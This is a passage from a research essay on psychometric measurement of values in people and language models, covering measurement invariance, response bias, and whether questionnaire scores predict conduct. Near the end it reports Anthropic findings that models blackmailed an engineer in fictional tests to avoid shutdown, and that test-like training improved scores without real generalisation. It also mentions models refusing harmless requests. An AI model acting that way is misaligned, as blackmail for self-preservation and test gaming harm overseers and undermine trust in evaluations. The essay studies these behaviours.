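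He grants that a theory without special amounts is simpler, other things being equal. The strongest evidence against the principle would therefore be a judgement about distributions that no rule without a special amount can match, and that people still accept after reflecting on it. For example, someone might refuse to let one person fall from a wonderful life to a barely tolerable one for the sake of a larger total, but accept the same proportional loss when everyone's life is far better.

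## Does the same score mean the same thing for different people and for language models?

A government that adds up its citizens' utilities has to assume that one unit of utility counts the same in everyone. Similarly, a researcher who ranks countries by average benevolence assumes that two people in different countries who care equally about their friends will tick the same box on a survey. This assumption is safe only if the survey has measurement invariance, meaning that it relates to the value it measures in the same way in every group. The problem now extends to language models, because researchers give them questionnaires written for people and compare the scores.

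### Intercepts and loadings

The usual test, which Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022) explain in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, starts from a model of how someone answers an item:

y = ν + λη + ε.

Here y is the answer and η is the latent variable, such as how much the person values benevolence. The intercept ν is the answer expected from someone whose η is zero. The loading λ is how much the answer rises when η increases by one unit, and ε is error.

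Suppose a translator softens the wording of an item about forgiveness, so that people in country B agree with it more readily than people in country A. The intercept is 3.0 in A and 3.5 in B, and the loading is 1 in both. People in both countries value benevolence equally, with an average η of 1. The average answer is 3.0 + 1 = 4.0 in A and 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 in B, so B wrongly looks half a point more benevolent. If the benevolence score were the average of four items and the translator had softened only this one, the gap in the score would be an eighth of a point. The softer wording can also hide a real difference. If the average η in B were 0.5, both countries would average 4.0 on the item.

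Unequal loadings distort the size of differences within each group. If λ were 1 in A and 0.5 in B, the same difference in benevolence between young and old people would look twice as large in A as in B. Researchers therefore distinguish three levels of invariance.

| Level | What must match across groups | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which latent variable | Nothing yet |
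| Metric | Also the loadings | How the latent variable changes with other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The groups' averages |

To test for these levels, researchers fit the model to all the groups at once, then force the loadings to be equal, and then the intercepts. If the fit gets much worse at one of these steps, they conclude that the parameters they just made equal actually differ between groups. An earlier review cited by Leitgöb and colleagues found that very few comparative studies run such tests before comparing groups. Surveys of many countries often fail these tests. Researchers may then look for a subset of countries that passes, or assume that most items work the same way across countries and use a method that allows for a few that don't.

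The test also can't distinguish people who care more about a value from people who give higher answers to every item. If people in B answered half a point higher on every item, and the loadings were all equal, the model would fit just as well on the assumption that they cared half a unit more about the value. Centring would remove such a shift if it affected all ten of Schwartz's values, but would then allow comparisons only of how people prioritise the values. Researchers can also include items that a benevolent person would disagree with. Someone who simply favours high answers would agree with both these and the ordinary items.

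### The quarrel over cross-national surveys

The political scientist Christian Welzel thinks these tests have too much authority. He created an index of emancipative values, which uses the World Values Survey to score support for autonomy, choice, equality and having a voice. Sokolov (2018) reports in *The Index of Emancipative Values* that the index's measurement model is misspecified. Rudnev (2016) writes about the dispute in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*. He had tried to test a separate index of self-expression values, but it varied so much between countries that his models would not converge on an answer.

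Welzel and Ronald Inglehart had already replied to this kind of criticism in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). They argued that only a construct's links to things outside the questionnaire show whether it captures anything real. Even if the items of an index hardly correlate among individuals, national averages can still be strongly linked to other features of the countries.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) added a statistical argument in *Non-Invariance?* that failing an invariance test does not show that people in different cultures read the items differently. If almost everyone in one country chooses the highest answer to two questions about religion, intensely and moderately religious people give the same answers, so the answers to one question hardly predict the answers to the other. In a country with more varied views, the two questions correlate strongly. An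 invariance test will detect this difference even if everyone understands the questions in the same way. Welzel and colleagues also conclude that such failures do not harm an index's links with other variables.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) make three objections in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* and argue that violations of invariance can "distort conclusions substantially".

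Factor models for ordered categories treat "strongly agree" as covering everyone above some threshold, so they allow for the crowding Welzel describes at the highest answer.

Meuleman and colleagues also think he gives too little theoretical support for his view that the index is formative, meaning that its components define it and need not share a cause, as with the Human Development Index. Even if he is right, the components must be comparable across countries. The Human Development Index can include life expectancy because a year is equally long in Zimbabwe and Norway, but researchers can't assume that "strongly agree" means the same thing in both countries.

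Their most important objection is that links to other variables are evidence for an index only if its scores are already comparable. Suppose that people in four countries value autonomy equally, but people in richer countries tend to choose higher answers to every question. From the poorest country to the richest, the average scores are 3.0, 3.2, 3.4 and 3.6. A researcher whose theory predicts that wealth makes people value autonomy will find an almost perfect match and take it as support for both the theory and the index. In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel and his colleagues reply that they have proved mathematically that differences between group averages on closed scales can produce non-invariance. This is a good reason not to treat every failed invariance test as a sign of a difference in meaning, but it doesn't help with these four countries, whose averages are all near the middle of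 the scale.

I would put the burden of proof on the person making the comparison.

A failed test doesn't settle whether two countries differ. A researcher who reports that people in one country care more about autonomy therefore still needs evidence that people in both countries use the answer scale in the same way. If she only wants to predict something from the national scores, she can check whether the predictions work.

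### Items that run the other way

Comparing people with language models is harder than comparing people with each other, because we have less reason to expect that models and people produce answers in the same way. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reported that loadings, which measure how strongly each answer is related to a trait, differed substantially between models and people. Either the models lacked personality in the human sense, or the tests measured something else in them.

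In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) identify one thing the tests may measure. They gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. The questionnaire mixes forward-keyed items, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, with reverse-keyed ones, such as "I keep my cool". Anxious people should agree with the forward-keyed items and disagree with the reverse-keyed ones.

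Meyer and colleagues assume that an answer depends on a trait, θ, and on a bias, b, towards one end of the scale whatever the item is about. With m as the midpoint, and leaving out error, the expected answers are

- forward-keyed item: θ + b
- reverse-keyed item: 2m − θ + b

On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious woman with a θ of 4 and no bias answers 4 to the forward-keyed items and 2 to the reverse-keyed ones. A model with a θ of 3 and a bias of 1 answers 4 to both. On a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, both would get the same neuroticism score.

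If respondents differ mostly in the trait, those with high averages on forward-keyed items have low averages on reverse-keyed ones, so the two averages correlate negatively. If respondents differ mostly in bias, the averages correlate positively. Across the five personality traits, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. The share of the differences that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so bias accounts for 9% of the differences in people and 84% in models. Across all five traits, the share was 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models.

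Five of the models gave the same number to every item. Without them, the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74. Removing reverse-keyed items that contained a negation, which models can mishandle, changed little. The models also did not all tend to agree with the items, since some leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones.

The bias also makes questionnaires look more reliable than they are. Across 29 personality and risk measures, the more evenly a measure mixed forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the less the models' answers to different items agreed (a correlation of −0.95). On measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha was between .85 and .96, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced measures, the agreement between items fell to about zero.

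These percentages describe how respondents differ from one another, not what makes up any one model's answers. If developers had trained every model to be equally calm, the models would hardly differ in the trait, and even a small bias would account for most of the remaining variation. This probably explains part of the result for the ten proprietary models. Their bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly double on openness and extraversion. The open models were more biased. The results are therefore a strong reason not to rank models by such scores, but a weaker reason to doubt that a particular model's answers are calm.

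Meyer and colleagues tested personality and attitudes to risk, not values. But a model that favours high answers would get a high raw score for benevolence, because Schwartz's four benevolence portraits all describe benevolent people. Centring would cancel a bias that was the same for all 40 portraits, so a model's centred profile is safer to interpret than its raw scores.

### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

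Models' scores may share more than a bias towards one end of the scale. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, values, emotion and well-being. They computed one summary score per questionnaire for each model, then found the combination of these scores that captured the most variation between models. This first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and the next for 12.0%. Questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty all had correlations with the first component above .9 in absolute value, although they are supposed to measure different things.

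Plisiecki and colleagues call the first component the Pinocchio dimension because it seems partly to reflect how readily a model claims to have inner experiences. To test this, they asked the models to answer as a typical human. They then rescored each model's original answers, giving most weight to the items on which the models no longer disagreed with each other. The new scores correlated at .86 with the first component. Three psychology interns who did not know the hypothesis also rated 300 items. Models high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner life, but they had a stronger tendency to agree less with socially desirable statements, which put a person in a good light.

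The explanation is incomplete, because the six properties that the interns rated accounted for only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items related to the component. Part of the component may also be the bias that Meyer and colleagues describe. A follow-up, *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026), found that scores on a scale of this kind of self-description correlated at .44 to .64 with an index of agreeing regardless of content. It also supports the original reading, because the spread between models shrank to 40% of its usual size when they answered as a typical human.

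This matters for a value such as hedonism. A man who says a pleasure-loving person is "not like me at all" probably doesn't care much for pleasure. A model may give the same answer because its developers trained it not to claim that it feels anything. In that case, the model's intercept in the equation is lower, so its score and the man's aren't on the same scale.

### Models that answer as somebody else

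Some researchers avoid this difficulty by asking models to play particular people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had the models fill in questionnaires about work as those employees. The models reproduced the direction of the relationships found in people, such as the link between attitudes to change and engagement at work. But their answers varied less, with a standard deviation within each questionnaire of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for people. When the researchers built a formula from the models' answers and applied it to real employees, its predictions were on average less accurate than assuming every employee was average.

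The follow-up to this audit, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), shows how easily researchers can mishandle reverse-keyed items. Answers to 13 such items were already reversed in the human data file but not in the model file. The same positive attitude therefore had a high number in one file and a low number in the other, which roughly doubled the apparent gap between people and models on these items. After the correction, GPT-5.4 mini fell from first place among the models to tenth.

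*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tests invariance directly by comparing people with models that received information about them. In many conditions, the items grouped into the same five personality traits for both, which is configural invariance. In others, some items did not fit this structure, including, for example, four reverse-keyed agreeableness items when Qwen 3.5 Plus received only demographic information. Configural invariance alone does not justify comparing averages, because that also requires equal loadings and intercepts.

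### Rankings that hold while scores move

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) built *GYROval* for the more modest aim of comparing models only with one another. It contains 224 short scenarios, each with two reasonable courses of action. The scenarios cover the two axes that Inglehart and Welzel drew from the World Values Survey, one from sacred to secular values and the other from obedient to emancipative values. A model's score is the share of its choices that fall at the secular or emancipative end.

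The scores depended heavily on the model's role in the scenario. Averaged over 20 models, the share was 80% when the models judged someone else's behaviour and 57% when they acted as an agent. The ranking of the models was more stable. On the emancipative axis, rankings from different roles correlated at .65 on average, and rankings from the English and Russian versions correlated at .90. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role on both axes.

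The order of the models changed between roles because some models' scores moved much more than others. On the emancipative axis, DeepSeek v3.2 varied by 7 percentage points between roles and GigaChat 2 Max by 46. Models in the middle of the table moved by 9 to 14 places. On the sacred–secular axis, rankings from different roles correlated at only .35. Each role used different scenarios, so even perfectly stable models would have reached only about .56, but this leaves much of the reordering unexplained. It is reasonable to trust *GYROval* on which models are at the top and bottom, but not on the order of those in between.

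Stable rankings also don't show that the scores measure values. In 129 of the 141 items that Didenko and colleagues could classify, the second option stood for the secular or emancipative end. The order of the options was fixed, so a model that tended to choose the second option would look secular and emancipative, and would keep its high rank in every role and language. A pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but its records don't include the number of items or the size of the effects. Didenko and colleagues plan to repeat part of the test with the options swapped. They have not given the scenarios to human participants, so a model's score of 80% cannot be compared with a person's score.

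### Forcing the same trade-offs on people and models

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) directly compares people and language models using the Q-sort method. Thirty-five people sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. The column sizes were fixed: each end column held only eight statements, and the middle one held 28. Twelve models ranked the same statements from first to last, and a program divided each ranking into columns of the same sizes.

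Nobody can place every statement at the top, and every sort has the same average and spread, so a general tendency to agree cannot affect the result. But like Rokeach's rankings, a sort shows only a person's or model's priorities, not how much they care about each statement.

Zheng and colleagues found three typical viewpoints among the people. The largest group, of 22, prioritized protecting others and empathy. Eight people stressed civic decency, and five stressed liberty and accountability. To compare a model with these viewpoints, the researchers had it sort the statements ten times and used the differences between its sorts to map how the statements relate to each other. They then measured how well this map matched one derived from the people.

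This last step is questionable because the human map comes from disagreements between people, whereas a model's map comes from variation between its own repeated answers. A model that gave the same sensible ranking ten times would have no map. In such cases, Zheng and colleagues report the measure as undefined and instead correlate the model's average ranking with each human viewpoint. This simpler comparison seems better, since it measures whether the model and a group of people put the same things first. It still needs a wider sample of people, and checks with different prompts, because the wording of the prompt noticeably affected the results.

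### Converting one value model into another

The largest comparison of this kind, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), converted about 95,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey into scores on Schwartz's ten values. It did the same for 106 models, each queried 150,000 times. The models clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range. Most were further from the nearest country than the two most different countries were from each other.

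Didenko and colleagues argue that such frameworks are "mutually non-translatable", because a position on Schwartz's self-direction has no direct counterpart on the sacred–secular axis. This is true of finished scores. One person who believes in hell may enjoy deciding everything for herself while another prefers to follow custom, so a person's place on the sacred–secular axis doesn't determine her self-direction. But Zhang and colleagues start from people's answers, not from their positions on the two axes. A researcher could score the same answers by a different rule, for example by counting a preference for freedom over security towards self-direction.

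The new rule needs its own evidence, because the questions were not written to cover Schwartz's definitions. Researchers could ask the same people to complete both the World Values Survey and the Portrait Values Questionnaire. If the converted benevolence scores agreed with the portrait scores for benevolence, and agreed less with scores for other values, the conversion would be sound for people. Researchers would have to check it again for models, whose answers may relate to each other differently.

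The comparison has two further problems. Zhang and colleagues calculate that about 92% of the squared distance between models and countries comes from differences in average scores. Researchers should not compare averages without scalar invariance, and a shared habit of giving positive answers, or of denying inner experience, could shift the averages of all the models together. Zhang and colleagues also report that 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the people of any country, but this compares each model's repeated answers with the answers of many different people. One person who took the survey a thousand times would probably also vary less than the people of their country do.

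### What an average leaves out

Zhang and colleagues are right to record each model's whole range of answers, not just its mean. In an earlier study, Didenko's team found that two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, chose clearly individualist options in some scenarios and clearly collectivist ones in others, so their averages made them look moderate. *GYROval* can hide the same variation, as its designers acknowledge, because a share of choices is also an average.

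Averages can also hide minorities. Suppose that 80% of a country's people put freedom before security and 20% put security first. A model that always chooses freedom may score closer to the national average than any other model, yet it never expresses the minority's view. In her doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues that evaluations which reduce values to a single score push such views aside. Her World Values Benchmark gives a model each survey question in several wordings, estimates how likely the model is to give each answer, and compares these probabilities with the spread of answers in each country. On a question about having gay neighbours, PaLM, a Google model from 2022, was closest to Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands.

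Matching a country's spread of answers is a sensible goal for a model that stands in for survey respondents, but it is less clearly right for an assistant. If an assistant asked for advice recommends security at random one time in five, it does not usefully represent the minority who favor it. Explaining both views would represent them better.

### What would justify comparing people with models

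Suppose a newspaper reports that a model is more benevolent than the average Dutch adult. This claim compares averages, so it requires scalar invariance between people and models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes the standard check, which is to estimate the loadings and intercepts separately from human and model answers and test whether they differ significantly.

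Choosing a sample of models is hard. Repeated answers from one model show only how much that model's answers vary. Different models are not fully independent respondents, since many come from the same few developers. In *GYROval*, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT gave identical answers to all 214 scenarios for which both produced usable responses, so two of the 20 listed models were in effect one respondent. Even 100 models may be too few to estimate the intercepts of a 40-item questionnaire with much confidence.

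Before attempting this, researchers would have to rule out simpler explanations. They would need equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, options in both orders, and several wordings of each question. Balanced items would still miss a model that consistently gives the flattering answer, because it would agree with "I help my friends" and disagree with "I ignore my friends", just as a benevolent person would. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models shifted towards flattering answers by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they saw more of a questionnaire. To distinguish benevolence from a tendency to give flattering answers, researchers have to observe what the model does when helping someone conflicts with another goal.

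The newspaper could make a weaker claim with less evidence. If the model and a good sample of Dutch adults had sorted the same statements using the same columns, and the model's order stayed stable across different prompts, the newspaper could report that both ranked helping friends above gaining power, but not that the model cares about friends as much as the adults do.

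## Do value scores predict conduct?

If a newspaper reports that a model ranks helping friends above gaining power, many readers will expect the model to act that way. Researchers can test this expectation by comparing models' scores with what the same models do, which doesn't require showing measurement invariance between people and models. But people disagree about whether a mismatch would count against the score.

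Suppose a man sincerely values his friends but works every evening and never visits them. A strict operationalist would accept his high benevolence score because it records his answers. Borsboom would ask whether his benevolence caused those answers, which it could have done even if he never acts on it. Cronbach and Meehl would treat his conduct as evidence, but would weigh it against everything else they know about him, including his working hours. A charity choosing volunteers to visit patients mostly needs to know whether he will turn up. Similarly, people who consult a language model's value scores usually want to know what the model will do for its users.

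In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) distinguish value traits from value states. A trait is how much a value matters to someone in general, and a state is how much it matters to them during a particular act. Someone with a strong benevolence trait is more sensitive to occasions for helping, but does not help every time. A fair test therefore compares scores with conduct over many occasions.

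### How far people act on their values

In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) compared how much people cared about each of Schwartz's ten values with how often they behaved in everyday ways that should express it. The links with behaviour were strong for stimulation and tradition, moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms hide part of the connection. If almost everyone visits a sick parent because the family expects it, the visits are weak evidence of who values benevolence.

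Later work supports the general pattern. In a Russian study also called *Values and behavior*, Schwartz and Butenko (2014) found that 18 of the 19 values in the refined list correlated more strongly with the behaviour chosen to express them than with any other behaviour. In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022) describe the usual relations as weak to moderate, but found stronger ones among people who rate a value highly.

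A correlation between a value and a behavior can also be weak because people do the same thing for opposite reasons. One donor may give to charity to help others, and another to gain status. Donations might then correlate with neither benevolence nor power, even though each donor acted on one of those values.

Most of this research relies on people's own reports of what they do. Skimina and colleagues reduced the risk of forgetting by asking 374 people, seven times a day for a week, what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes. But someone who likes to seem kind can still exaggerate both her values and her good deeds, so the human baseline, though modest, is probably a little too high.

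### Questionnaire answers and everyday replies

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares eight open models' answers to questionnaires with the replies the same models were likely to give to ordinary users. The replies come from Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real queries with five possible replies to each. Some of the queries are from conversations with chatbots, and others are from Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. For the dataset, 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking. A reply counts as expressing benevolence if people's ratings of it correlated at .30 or more with their benevolence scores.

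Song and colleagues then calculated how probable each model found each reply. A model's score for a value v is

score(v) = mean over queries s of [mean over replies r expressing v of log P(r | s)],

where P(r | s) is the probability that the model would answer query s with exactly the words of r. They ranked the ten values by this score and compared the ranking with the one from the questionnaires. They did the same for five personality traits. The table gives the average rank correlations.

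| Profiles compared | Values | Personality |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaires | .74 | .77 |
| Long questionnaire and replies | .31 | .26 |
| Short questionnaire and replies | .28 | .11 |

The models differed widely, which the averages do not show. The correlation between the long value questionnaire and the replies was .72 for Qwen 2.5 72B but −.08 for Qwen 3 30B. In all eight models, power scored higher and hedonism lower in the replies than in the questionnaire. Most other values rose in some models and fell in others, so researchers cannot correct questionnaire scores with a single adjustment.

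These low correlations would mean little if the replies were unrelated to what the questionnaires measure. Song and colleagues checked this with the human data. They used four-fifths of the participants to work out which replies went with which values, then tested the remaining fifth, repeating this until every participant had been tested. People gave higher ratings to replies that matched their own questionnaire profiles, which shows that the replies carry information about human values. But saying that a reply resembles one's own thinking is another self-report, so the result does not show that people's scores predict what they would write.

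The probability score has a weakness too, because it depends on a reply's length and phrasing as well as its values. If a model gives every word a log-probability of −2, a 50-word reply scores −100 and a 60-word reply scores −120, whatever values they express. Song and colleagues found that the gap remained after they adjusted for length. To check that the five supplied replies to each query were plausible for a model, they ranked them by probability alongside ten replies the model had written. The most probable supplied reply typically came fourth out of 15. But unusual phrasing also makes a reply less probable, so some of the disagreement with the questionnaires may come from style.

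### Do models recognise what an item measures?

On the long value questionnaire, the models gave similar answers to items about the same value. The value an item belonged to accounted for 53% of the variation in a model's answers, compared with 23% when Song and colleagues shuffled the labels at random. For the replies, the figure was about 4%, no better than chance. Human ratings of the same replies grouped by value, but only weakly (8.4%, against 2.3% by chance).

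One explanation is that models recognise what a questionnaire item is about and answer accordingly. A personality item about having "a forgiving nature" practically names agreeableness. A reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend may also reflect agreeableness, but contains no such clue.

To test this, Song and colleagues showed seven of the models an item and the definition of a value or trait, and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the answers by F1, which is 1 if a model finds every correct match and makes no false ones. The average F1 ranged from .69 to .83 across the four questionnaires and was .09 for the replies.

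This shows that models could be basing their answers on a value's label, but people can also tell that an item about helping friends concerns kindness, and we don't conclude that their answers are meaningless. The low figure for the replies is also hard to interpret. The dataset links replies to values through correlations in human ratings, so a reply can appeal to benevolent people without saying anything obviously benevolent. A psychologist might also fail to recognise the value linked to such a reply.

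Song and colleagues ran a more direct test by disguising all 84 items from the long value and personality questionnaires. For example, they replaced "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of variation explained by personality traits fell from 49% to 24%, with a drop in all eight models. The share explained by values fell only from 53% to 43%, with a drop in five of the eight. The disguise also worked less well for the value items, where the models' recognition score fell only from .70 to .63. Recognition therefore explains much of the consistency in personality answers, but the evidence that it does the same for values is only suggestive.

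Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow users' requests, seems to strengthen the effect. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after this training. The share of variation that the values explained rose from 42% to 61% on the original value items but stayed at about 45% on the disguised items.

The same divide appeared when models were told to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone over 80 or someone on the political left. A score of 1 meant that a model's values shifted in exactly the same direction as those of real people in the European Social Survey, and 0 meant no relation. The average was .60 for the long questionnaire and −.03 for the replies. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would conclude that the models imitate these groups fairly well.

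### Ratings, choices and free answers

Models also choose between options and write their own answers, and these may reveal different priorities. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 35 language model configurations the same 5,144 situations. Each configuration rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote a free answer. It also filled in Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire.

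The questionnaire profile had almost no relation to the values in the free answers, with a median correlation of .037 across the 14 configurations with usable data. Ratings of concrete responses were much better predictors. In the median configuration, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. All 17 configurations with usable data on this test did better than chance, and ten passed every check that Chetvergov and colleagues had set in advance.

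GLM-4.7's answers in one situation differed between formats. It gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all its pairwise comparisons. Its free answer was about legal options, safety and regaining control. An average of the three value profiles would not describe any of these answers well.

The figure of .037 probably exaggerates the gap. Schwartz's rules turn questionnaire answers into scores, but a program has to infer values from free text, and the main one Chetvergov and colleagues used found no values in 47% of the answers. The questionnaire portraits are also unrelated to the situations the models wrote about. When the researchers applied the same program to the responses that models had rated and to their free answers, the two value profiles had a median correlation of .43. Because the program detected values in too few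 texts, the researchers leave open whether these profiles match rather than conclude that they are unrelated.

The researchers did find other consistency in the models' behaviour. In all 17 configurations with enough data, the model later preferred its own free answer to the responses they supplied. This may only reflect a preference for its own style, but a model can behave consistently in a way that ten value scores do not describe.

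### Questions written for models

The mismatch might come from using questions designed for people. Juan Manuel Contreras tests this possibility in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* with 300 items he wrote about what language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models answered each item 30 times, and their answers formed five reliable dimensions. He then collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary prompts. People rated 300 of these replies on the same dimensions, and three language models rated all of them.

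The human and model raters agreed moderately about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of .51. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only .09. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, or how cautious a model is. Human ratings of it had a reliability of .62, so accurate self-descriptions could have correlated with them at nearly .8, but the actual correlation was −.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

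Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of .40, but with only 25 models the true correlation could be anywhere from −.18 to .70. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12). Even so, the results make it hard to attribute the whole gap to human vocabulary.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on established scales of sexism, racism and morality. The scales related to each other roughly as they do in people. For example, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of .47). A researcher who looked only at these correlations could have declared the scales valid.

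Jung and colleagues also gave the models a task to go with each scale. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to American cities, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. The scores correlated weakly or negatively with behaviour in these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but wrote letters for women that dwelt on their warmth, and such language can count against applicants for senior jobs.

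A statement such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. The scores were also too unstable to predict much. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items. Each scale had only one task, and someone could object that a warm letter is a poor measure of sexism.

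### Changing the answers and changing the conduct

Some researchers have found that models' values and behaviour change together. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, trained three small models to give the lowest rating to statements expressing one of Schwartz's values and to keep their usual ratings for the rest. They then gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model trained to give security the lowest rating should be more likely to blame the person who refused.

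On average, the models' verdicts moved in the expected direction, with gains on an index of this movement of 5% for Falcon3, 11% for LLaMA 3.1 and 19% for Qwen3. Training on security had the largest effect, 61% in Qwen3. Training on conformity changed the models' survey answers but did not move any model's verdicts in the expected direction. GPT-4o had labelled each post with the value it involved and the verdict to expect, and two people who checked 290 of the posts mostly found these labels reasonable.

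These results show that training a model on survey answers can affect its judgements outside the survey, but not that its original survey score would have predicted those judgements. Similarly, an exercise programme can make people both stronger and happier even if their strength was a poor guide to their happiness beforehand. A model's verdict on someone else's dispute is also quite different from its own conduct.

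Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, changed models' values with prompts such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power." Across seven models, the links between values and behaviour resembled those in human studies, with an average correlation of .59 between the two patterns. But the behaviour was mostly measured with other questionnaires, about matters such as helping people and giving to charity, and a model can infer from the prompt how to answer them. The closest thing to conduct was a game that involved choosing between money for oneself and for charity, but a model has no money to lose. These results are good evidence that models can play a consistent character, which is useful for simulating people, but we can't infer from them how a model behaves without the prompt.

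### Training on the test and teaching reasons

Even if developers score conduct directly instead of using questionnaires, the scores can mislead, as *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's earlier research had found that models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. On three tests of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

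Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 cases similar to the test in which an AI declined to misbehave, but the model's rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Developers who relied on the test would have overestimated how much the model had improved, much as Goodhart's law predicts.

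Another kind of training generalised better. In its examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, so the AI never has to resist temptation itself. These examples produced the same improvement as the large set of test-like cases with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better in the audit. The quality of the advice was crucial, because the rate of misbehaviour was 19% when Claude had not first rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why.

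Kutasov and colleagues trained a series of experimental models on documents about the constitution. Models that gave better answers to open questions about Claude's values also tended to do better on the blackmail test. Some models had received more of this training than others, which could have improved both results. Still, open questions seem more promising here than asking models whether they agree with short statements. The models' answers also depended on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

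The advice experiment provides the kind of evidence needed to support a value score, because a value should affect conduct in situations that differ from those used to teach or measure it. The experiment does not prove that the model acquired a value in the sense that a person has one. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that even a score of zero on their tests does not guarantee safety elsewhere.

### Who measures the conduct?

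All these comparisons assume that researchers measured conduct correctly. They often use a language model as the judge, because human judges are slow and expensive. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers adopted model judges before establishing what those judges measure.

Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that its ratings correlate with human ones. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that this is weak evidence if the human ratings are doubtful. In one popular collection of summaries they discuss, human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5, using a definition based on grammar and the quality of individual sentences. Later studies tested judges on this collection, but one gave the judge no definition of fluency, another wrote its own, and some changed the scale. Judges also tend to apply criteria in ways that differ from their definitions,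 and to mix criteria together. A judge scoring benevolence might likewise give higher scores for a friendly tone.

Contreras found signs of this problem. The judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at .87 with word count, while people's correlated at .44, so the judges were mostly measuring length. On responsiveness, a broad dimension of being a good assistant, models' self-descriptions correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but at only .18 with people's. Perhaps models describe a good assistant in much the same terms that other models use to recognise one. The difference between these two correlations is barely statistically significant, but a researcher who used only judges would have concluded that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate.

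Human raters are not fully reliable either. When three people labelled the values in 200 of the free answers from *STONIC*, their agreement on whether a value was present was .42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One program matched the majority's labels fairly well, with an F1 of .81 on the 91 answers the researchers could compare, but the majority may have been wrong where the labellers were split. Measures of conduct are most trustworthy when they record a definite act, because it is easier to tell whether a model sent a blackmail threat than whether its advice expresses the value of security.

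### A bad questionnaire or an absent value?

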